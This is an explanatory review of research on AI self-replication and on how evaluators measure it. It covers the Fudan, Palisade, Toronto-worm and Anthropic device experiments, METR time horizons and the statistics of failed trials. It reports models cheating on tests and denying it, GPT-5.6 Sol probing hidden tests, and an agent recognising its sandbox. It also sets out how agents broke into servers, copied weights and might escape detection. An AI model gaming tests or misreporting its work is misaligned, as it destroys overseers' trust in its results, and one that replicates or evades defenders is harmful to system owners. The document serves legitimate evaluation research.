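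Tests of copying weights have a similar problem. The Institute tested agents against security measures of several strengths, but these were stand-ins for the security at an AI company. A high score shows that an agent can defeat defences of the tested type. To apply that result to a particular company, a reader would have to know how the company protects its weights, and companies have good reasons to keep that secret.

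Agents may also behave differently when a simulation is unconvincing. In April 2026 the Institute described an open-source agent that identified the Institute by name from inside a sandbox, despite countermeasures. An agent that recognises a test might refuse to continue, which lowers its score, or look for flaws in the scoring, which can raise it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models the Institute examined had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The same problem could affect any automatically marked test, although these were not RepliBench tasks. An evaluator has to read the record of what the agent did to tell whether a pass is genuine.

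Even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. The Institute has proposed testing the whole process in realistic security environments next, but has said that such tests are difficult to build because real systems are complex.

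## Experiments in which models copied themselves

Four research groups have tested replication from start to finish, in settings much simpler than the realistic ones the AI Security Institute has proposed. Fudan University, Palisade Research and a group led from the University of Toronto were third parties, and Anthropic was a developer. In all four groups' tests, agents set up working models on other machines. In the simplest case they copied files to a machine they could already use, and in the most demanding they broke into a couple of dozen unfamiliar ones.

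### Copying to a machine the agent could already use

The Fudan researchers published first, in December 2024. They reported that an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had copied itself in half of its trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90 percent. ("70B" means that the model has about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.) The researchers concluded that AI systems had crossed a "red line".

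Their larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, followed in March 2025 and tested 32 models in ten trials each. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself but not how. Without human help, the agent had to log in to a second machine, copy its scaffold and weights there, install any missing software and start the copy. A trial succeeded if the new model and scaffold were running and answered messages.

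Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves at least once. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. These rates are imprecise because each model had only ten trials, and seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 89 percent. A model with a 20 percent chance of success would fail all ten trials about one time in nine, so some of the 21 models that never succeeded may have been able to copy themselves.

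The researchers simplified the task in two ways. They defined self-replication as copying to a device the agent already has access to, so no agent had to break in anywhere or buy anything. They also ran both "machines" as containers, which are isolated software environments, on one physical server, so switching off that server would have stopped both the original and the copy. In extra tests, some agents still copied themselves when the target had missing tools, a restricted network or too little disk space.

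Whether these agents crossed a red line depends on how the line is defined. The Fudan researchers pointed out that many international statements on AI safety list self-replication as a line AI must not cross, and that OpenAI had classed self-replication "with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk. An agent given a goal but no procedure arguably fits OpenAI's wording.

The main objection is that this self-copying falls short of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), because the agents did not earn money or obtain compute, and the researchers supplied the second machine.

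OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested models that ranked well above Fudan's on public leaderboards, and had judged the risk of self-replication to be low. The Fudan researchers complained that the companies had not published enough detail about their scaffolds for anyone to repeat the tests. They published their own scaffold, which had the model explain its situation at every step, list what was missing and plan three steps ahead. Better elicitation may account for part of the difference in results. But the companies had scored separate tasks of their own design, so low scores on those tasks don't contradict a success at Fudan.

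The objection about ARA seems right, since installing a program on another machine and starting it is routine administrative work that many companies would want an agent to do. Fudan's result still mattered because it showed that installation was no longer much of an obstacle, even for fairly small open-weight models. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic has since dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

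### Breaking in first

Palisade Research published that paper in May 2026. In its experiments, the agent started without access to the target server and had to break in before it could install anything there.

Palisade's researchers still gave the agent a lot of help. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in, obtain login details and set up a full copy of itself. The target ran a web application with no defences and one planted flaw that was easy to exploit. The application stored a login for the machine itself, which real applications rarely do. The machine also had the expensive processors and disk space that the copy needed.

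| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The success rates in Palisade's summary exclude runs in which the model refused. This is reasonable for measuring capability, and someone who wanted to release such an agent could reword the request or train an open-weight model not to refuse. But the 33 percent reported for GPT-5.4 is more than double the rate at which it both complied and succeeded with these prompts.

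The Claude and GPT models are closed, so they could not copy their own weights. The researchers put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B on the starting machine and had the closed models install those. The 81 percent is therefore Opus 4.6's success rate at breaking into a weakly defended machine and setting up another company's model there. The new agent would run on Qwen, which succeeded far less often than Opus 4.6 on the same task. Extrapolating from 81 percent would require assuming that Opus 4.6 had obtained its own weights and enough hardware to run them.

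Palisade also wrote that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33 percent of runs. With 48 and 36 runs, either true rate could lie between roughly 20 and 50 percent. The tasks also differed, because Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, which fit on one data-centre processor, while GPT-5.4 had to install a model of about 119 gigabytes that needs two. The Qwen agents could hand the installation to a second agent with a fresh memory, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session.

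The most informative results may be those that show where runs failed. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. Nearly all of the improvement came after the break-in, in moving large files and getting a model server to run. These are ordinary engineering skills that developers are trying hard to improve for reasons unrelated to replication. Palisade had made the break-ins easy, and its researchers describe the replication that follows a break-in as their main contribution.

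### Copies that make copies

A population can only grow if the copies can replicate too. Palisade tested this by saving the state of a machine that an agent had taken over, starting the copy there and giving it a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of runs at this second step and 6 percent at the third, again excluding refusals. An agent with one try at each of the three steps would complete all three about one time in a thousand, but most real attackers get more than one try.

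In those runs, the researchers' software restarted the copy at each step. They also tested a version in which the agent launched its successor itself. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs, and Qwen3.6-35B did so in 1 of 16.

Palisade then tested a chain of copies on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, copied its weights, scaffold and prompt there, and started the copy, which did the same to the third machine. The copy on the third machine then took over the fourth. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had planted a flaw on each target and arranged for each machine to find the next one under the same name, so no copy had to search for a target. They reported one completed chain, which shows that it can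 happen but not how often attempts succeed.

*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) described Palisade's work as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. Palisade's researchers believed only that they were the first to show a model break into a machine and then copy its own weights there, because Fudan had already shown copying without the break-in.

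### From one chain to thousands of copies

Palisade also built a public simulator of how agents would spread if they were as effective in the real world as in its tests. According to The Decoder, the simulation reached about 13,000 copies in twelve hours, assuming that targets never run out, and the researchers called this an upper limit.

If the simulation starts from a single copy, the population must double about every 53 minutes to reach 13,000 in twelve hours. After another twelve hours at that pace, there would be around 170 million copies, each needing its own vulnerable machine with suitable processors. That many such machines do not exist, so the assumption about targets must fail early. Palisade's researchers did not test whether an agent could find servers that have the right processors and that it can reach and break into, but they wrote that finding them is probably the main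 bottleneck outside the laboratory.

Security specialists also objected to the weakly defended targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look far less scary at a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins argued that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. Experts in the same article said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. Watkins worried more about human attackers who use AI than about AI systems roaming the internet.

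Palisade's researchers had anticipated some of these objections. They noted that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, that their agents moved the files in several different ways, and that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. To move 119 gigabytes in an hour, an agent needs a steady 260 megabits a second. That traffic would stand out in a law firm's office, but it might not in the kind of cluster the agent needs, where engineers load new models every week. The objection about traffic is therefore weaker than it first looks, but the objection about soft targets stands, and the researchers concede most of it in their paper.

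### A worm that chooses its own targets

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a study in which the agent could explore a whole network. They built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks use. This worm used an open-weight language model to devise an attack for each machine it encountered.

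The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines. The network mixed Linux servers, Windows computers and simple connected devices, and the researchers had planted weaknesses common in real companies. On average the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. (The paper gives the share under control as 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified gives the higher figure.) The longest line of descent reached seven generations.

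Not every copy of the worm included the model's weights. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the language model there. On weaker machines it installed only its scaffold, which sent queries to a captured machine that could run the model. Defenders could disable many of these scaffold-only copies at once by finding the machines that ran the model for them, although the worm could set up more than one such machine.

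The worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, by reading published security notices during the run, so it was not limited to attacks in its training data. Owners who take weeks to install a patch would have little protection against an agent that can turn a notice into an attack within days.

Guan and colleagues attribute much of their success to their scaffold. They argue that earlier evaluators underestimated small models, which reason well enough to attack a network but lack detailed technical knowledge. Their scaffold supplied that knowledge when the model needed it. Palisade used general-purpose scaffolds and did not tune them for the task, so small models could probably succeed more often than they did in its tests.

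The worm spread much more slowly than the copies in Palisade's simulator, growing from one machine to about 21 in a week, an average of one doubling every 38 hours. Part of the difference comes from the size of the network, since a worm on a network of 33 machines soon runs out of machines that are easy to infect. The rest is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from a run against a single known target.

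However, the researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide and built in features to contain it, so the results don't show how long it would last once defenders were looking for it. They also withheld parts of the scaffold and the attack tools from the paper, informed Canadian government bodies before publication, and planned to share the worm only with vetted researchers. Palisade, by contrast, published its code. The secrecy seems justified, but for now other researchers can't check how much of the worm's success came from the model and how much from the people who wrote its scaffold.

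### Household devices

In a study Anthropic published on October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman investigated whether agents could spread without any data-centre processors. The study is a developer's own research, although the models in its main experiments came from other developers. It includes three experiments that are easy to confuse.

Only the first experiment used cheap consumer devices bought for the purpose. The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026). At that speed, a modest agent run of 50,000 tokens would take about a day and a half. Nothing replicated. The researchers divided the model and set up the boxes by hand, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article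 on a Chinese financial news site.

The second experiment tested installation on unfamiliar hardware. An agent with 9 billion parameters got a different, 8-billion-parameter model running on eight of nine types of machine, including a gaming computer and a small hobbyist board. The same article reports that passing notes on earlier problems from one generation of agents to the next raised the installation success rate from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent. A population of agents could therefore get better at spreading without any change to its weights.

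In the third, GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, spread the 8-billion-parameter model across a firewalled network of eight emulated Android devices (software imitations running on cloud machines). It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had left the devices' debugging connection open without authentication, so the agent had no login to defeat. They therefore treated the results as an upper bound and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

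The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises the case that the tests were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the study doesn't show self-replication. The critics are right on the last point by the definitions in most of this literature, because GLM-5.2 distributed a smaller model and never moved its own weights. If someone had shut down GLM-5.2, the eight devices would have been left with the smaller model, which had not been shown to do the same job. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions that the tests left out some security steps.

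A worm that captured 2 million devices would be very hard to remove and would have about as much computing power as a small start-up. The Chinese article uses the example of Kimwolf, a real network of more than 2 million hijacked devices. In groups of 15, those devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model with 26 billion parameters. At the measured speed, the copies would together produce some 52,000 tokens a second, though the article gives a figure of 80,000, which it equates to the output of 40 high-end data-centre processors. That is five of the eight-processor servers priced earlier, which together would rent for about $700,000 a year.

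Smaller models run faster on cheap hardware but make more mistakes. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on an inexpensive home computer, where it generated 13 tokens a second. When given a list of three devices it could control, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. The test was only six prompts on one evening, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's finding that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but go wrong when they have to combine them.

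Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. At the end of October, Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) still treated self-replicating AI as a future prospect, and a less novel threat than it seemed. By December 5, with almost four weeks left in the year, there was no prominent report of a small model matching GLM-5.2.

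The answer also depends on the test. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion limit, had copied its own weights from machine to machine in May, five months before the forecast. Those machines were servers with data-centre processors, on which it is far easier to install a model than on a television box. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on the emulated devices would meet the forecast without having got past a login.

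### What the demonstrations establish

| Study | Who chose the target | Whose weights moved | Defences on the target | Could the copy pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024–2025 | Researchers | The agent's own | None to break through; the agent already had access | Not tested; researchers supplied the machine |
| Palisade, May 2026 | Researchers, who named it in the prompt | The agent's own for Qwen; Qwen's for Claude and GPT | One planted flaw, no monitoring | No earnings tested; would run on a stolen server |
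| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | The worm, within a network the researchers built | The worm's own, on machines able to run them | Common weaknesses planted across the network; no test of hiding | No earnings tested; would run on stolen machines |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | The agent, among eight emulated devices | A smaller model's, not the agent's | Debugging connection left open without authentication | No earnings tested; would run on other people's devices |

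No agent in the table earned any money. Earning money matters less for the last three designs than for the agents in METR's threat model, which rent their machines. A copy on a stolen server has no rent to pay, so whether the population grows depends on how many new machines each copy captures before somebody removes it.

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, and these studies show that current open-weight models can break into a weak server, copy themselves there and carry on. Models have improved since the tests, so success rates against the same targets would probably be higher today.

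The success rate on planted targets only partly determines how often self-copying would work against real machines. Suppose that a copy tries one machine an hour, always fails against properly defended machines, and succeeds at a fixed rate against machines as weak as Palisade's. To replace itself, it has to make at least one new copy before defenders remove it. The table below gives the share of machines that would have to be that weak for that to happen.

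| Time before removal | 6% success on weak machines | 33% success | 81% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 day | 69% | 13% | 5% |
| 12 hours | Impossible | 25% | 10% |

The values range from one machine in 200 to more than all the machines there are. The experiments provide rough values for the columns but none for the rows, because no defender tried to remove a copy in any of them. They also provide no estimate of the share of weak machines, because the researchers planted the weaknesses themselves. Surveys of real servers could estimate that share without releasing an agent. Measuring the time before removal would require a test in which a security team works against the agent on a network that the researchers have not weakened for it.

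## Task length as indirect evidence

Evaluators can also argue that an agent could not replicate even if they have not tested any part of replication. If an agent often fails at ordinary software tasks that take a skilled person a few hours, it is very unlikely to complete every step in METR's threat model and keep going for months. METR used this argument in August 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's later summary, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through rogue replication.

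The argument is convenient because the tests don't require forging documents or copying weights. But while evaluators can measure how long a task an agent can handle, the argument also requires them to guess how long a task replication would be, because nobody has observed a rogue population of agents surviving in the real world.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, not to how long the agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

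METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. The agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

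To turn these marks into a single number, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be rearranged as:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic (S-shaped) in the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the agent's passes and failures most probable, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

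Suppose that an agent passes 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. A curve with *h* at two hours and *β* at 1 fits these invented results exactly. A second agent could have the same horizon and a steeper curve:

| Task length | Success with *β* = 1 | Success with *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
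| 32 hours | 6% | 0.4% |

The second agent is more reliable on short tasks and much worse on long ones. METR therefore also reports an 80 percent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in five. It is 30 minutes for the first agent and an hour for the second. The gap between an agent's 50 and 80 percent horizons can be much wider in practice. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of a little over one hour.

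A covert operation might need far better odds than four in five, because one mistake could expose it. With *β* at 1, the formula implies that an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because doing so would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### GPT-5 and the size of the margin

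METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. So even among tasks of similar length, its success depended heavily on the kind of task.

Low scores are reassuring only if they reflect what the model can do. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating but suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

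The margin between GPT-5 and a capable rogue agent was large but temporary. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators would start to worry about replication at a horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes would have to double about six times to reach that level. On METR's first set of tasks, the horizon doubled every 109 days for models released since 2024. At that rate, it would reach 160 hours in June 2027.

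METR then added more tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, to about three and a half hours, and shortened the doubling time to 89 days. With those figures, the same calculation gives December 2026. GPT-5 had not changed, but the margin shrank by six months because METR tested it on a somewhat different set of tasks.

### Running out of hard tasks

The larger set had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them took people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–2026, described even this set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents passed so many of the tasks that the set could no longer show how good they were.

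A saturated task suite can still produce a horizon estimate, because the fitted curve extends past the longest task. But the estimate then depends heavily on choices that have little to do with long tasks. METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6 by changing its results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to perfect scores. Although this improved the results, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the few failures on very easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it fell to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

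Other reasonable ways of drawing the curve changed the 12-hour estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems. Errors in the times assigned to human completion of the tasks add more uncertainty, since about a fifth of METR's estimated lengths are probably wrong by more than a factor of four.

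In May 2026 METR added a notice to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. For the argument about replication, this meant the suite could still show that a weak agent fell short of a threshold of several weeks, but could no longer show this for a leading agent.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026 a second problem, cheating, made the measurement much less certain. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defined cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task prohibited. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

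METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

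The rule for counting cheating can greatly change an agent's success rate on a task. In a hypothetical case where an agent passes honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats four times, its success rate is 17 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if METR leaves out the cheating attempts, and 83 percent if cheating counts as success. If the agent cheats on every attempt, leaving those attempts out removes the task from the results. This happened with several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about GPT-5.6 Sol.

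None of the rules shows how the model would have done without cheating. If it cheated on a task it could have completed, the usual rule understates its ability, but if it cheated because it was stuck, counting the attempt as a success overstates it. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so another evaluator could get a different result from the same model.

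The usual rule is reasonable for an employer who wants to know whether an agent will do a job properly, but it is harder to defend in an argument about rogue agents, which would have no reason to follow a task's rules. Finding a hidden answer in a test environment takes some of the same skills as finding a login on a badly protected server. It doesn't require staying hidden from a security team, so the 270-hour figure isn't a good estimate of what the model could do as a rogue agent either.

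Without a usable horizon, METR relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve the text before METR published it.

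This is weaker evidence than METR had for GPT-5. The scores came from the developer, and a long-term trend can't show whether a particular model is well above it. METR also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with other models, whereas it had compared GPT-5 with what a dangerous agent would need to be able to do. If GPT-5.6 Sol is no better than the best existing models, that is reassuring about replication only if those models can't replicate, and a month earlier Palisade had reported that several of them could install working copies on weakly defended servers. METR's summary gives no separate conclusion about rogue replication.

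### From replication to AI research

By September 2026, METR was instead asking whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

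Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) that its own model, Opus 5.5, remained far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and it described the external testing as consistent with this.

These results are weak evidence about replication. An agent that is poor at choosing research directions could still be good at installing software on a server, which isn't difficult in the same way. For example, nobody would expect Qwen3.6-27B, the small model in Palisade's chain of copies, to replace Anthropic's scientists. A finding that a model can't automate AI research is therefore no substitute for the older finding that it couldn't sustain a rogue operation.

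METR extended its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A news article about the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

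The update also included a task that is hard to score automatically. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the designs. None was good enough to use. But METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar".

Faisal says that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Cost is probably a large part of the reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time METR had recruited people and they had finished the work, the best agents might be able to complete longer tasks.

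Statistical reanalyses suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than the figure for any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be 17 hours or 92. At the November rate of doubling, the horizon would take about a year to grow from 17 hours to the illustrative threshold of 160, but about three months from 92.

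Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks without METR's assumption that it does. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason to be careful with the early part of the trend, when models' horizons were passing through that range. Outside it, the relationship was close to METR's assumption, so the correction probably makes less difference to forecasts that start from several hours.

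### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can usually mark them. Much real work has none of these features. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. In one 2025 METR comparison on real software projects, an agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review.

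Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

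If the same gap applied to a rogue operation, leading agents would be much further from sustaining one than their horizons imply. The gap probably does apply to some parts of the operation, because an agent would have no automatic test for whether an investigator had noticed it, and its opponents would change their methods.

Other parts would be less demanding than office work. A human reviewer may reject working code because it is hard to maintain or doesn't fit the rest of the project. An agent that sets up a server for itself doesn't need anyone's approval, and untidy code is good enough as long as the copy runs. Employees also know much more about their own projects than an agent does, which makes agents look worse by comparison. A human intruder on a stranger's server would lack that knowledge too.

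### Whether replication is a long task

The argument from task length holds only if an agent must be able to do long tasks to replicate, which depends on whether the work can be split into short, independent tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a person or an agent can do each one separately. Earning money from many small jobs or breaking into many weak servers might be similar. Such an operation could run for a year without requiring an agent to do any task longer than a few hours.

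Copying itself to a second machine is evidently not a long task for an agent that already has access to that machine. The Fudan researchers' agents did it in 2024 with models much weaker than GPT-5. A short time horizon was therefore never good evidence that an agent couldn't copy itself, although it remained good evidence that the agent couldn't carry out a long campaign.

Retries matter here, as they did for RepliBench's scores. The first agent in the example above would have about an 89 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task at least once in ten tries, if the tries were independent. A population of agents could also try ten different targets instead of the same one ten times.

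Palisade's experiment is a rough check on whether horizons predict success at replication. GPT-5 never produced a working copy, while Opus 4.6, whose horizon is several times as long, usually did. This fits the idea that the skills behind a long horizon also help an agent to replicate, but two models are too few to establish how closely the two abilities are related.

The argument from task length may now be more useful for small open-weight models than for the leading ones, because METR's existing tasks are still hard enough to measure the small ones. Zhou and Freeman saw that such models had difficulty combining steps. Time-horizon tests are well suited to detecting this problem, and evaluators could repeat them as small models improve.

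## What a failed attempt in a test shows

If an agent sets up a working copy of itself in a test without cheating, it has shown that it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have been unlucky, had a poor scaffold, run out of tokens, refused, hit a fault in the test or underperformed on purpose. To treat the failure as evidence of inability, an evaluator has to show that the other explanations are unlikely.

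Evaluators can find it hard to put an upper limit on a model's abilities even when its scores are unremarkable. In September 2024, METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do.

### How much bad luck can explain

Suppose that an agent has the same chance of success, *p*, in every trial and that the trials are independent. Its chance of failing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate compatible with *n* failures at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

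*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent fails all 30 trials of a task, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 9.5 percent. An agent with that success rate would fail all 30 trials in about one test out of 20. A quick approximation of the bound is 3 divided by the number of trials, which gives 10 percent here.

A 9.5 percent success rate would be too low for an employee, but an agent that could try a thousand times would succeed about 95 times.

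| Trials, all failures | Highest compatible success rate | Expected successes in 1,000 tries at that rate | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 | Almost certain |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 5% |

Evaluators run far fewer than 58,000 trials of a long task. For its December 2025 report, the AI Security Institute normally ran each task ten times per model. In Palisade's experiment, GPT-5 produced no working copies in the 47 runs it did not refuse, which is compatible with any success rate from zero to 6 percent.

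The formula also gives too low a limit if the trials are not independent. Suppose 20 percent of servers are badly protected, and an agent always breaks into those and never into the others. Evaluators pick three servers at random and run ten trials on each. About half the time, none of the three is badly protected, so the agent fails all 30 trials and the formula gives a limit of 9.5 percent, although the agent's true success rate on a randomly chosen server is 20 percent. Repeating a trial on the same server always gives the same result, so the evaluators effectively have only three trials, for which the formula gives a limit of 63 percent.

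Evaluators pick tasks that are safe to run and that a computer can mark, so the tasks aren't a random sample either. A real agent could look for the easiest target. The statistical limit therefore applies only to the tasks in the test, and extending it to the real world takes a separate argument. That argument is easiest to make when the test was easier than real conditions. For example, if an agent repeatedly fails to copy itself to an unguarded machine that it can already use, it is unlikely to succeed on a guarded one.

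### Raising the score

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the aim as finding the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of further training, prompting or computing. Some further improvement is always possible, so evaluators have no obvious stopping point, and the paper does not specify how much effort is appropriate.

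A better scaffold can improve a model's results considerably. The AI Security Institute raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points after two weeks of work on the tools and instructions it gave the model. The Institute's best scaffold also used about 13 percent as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25 percent success rate.

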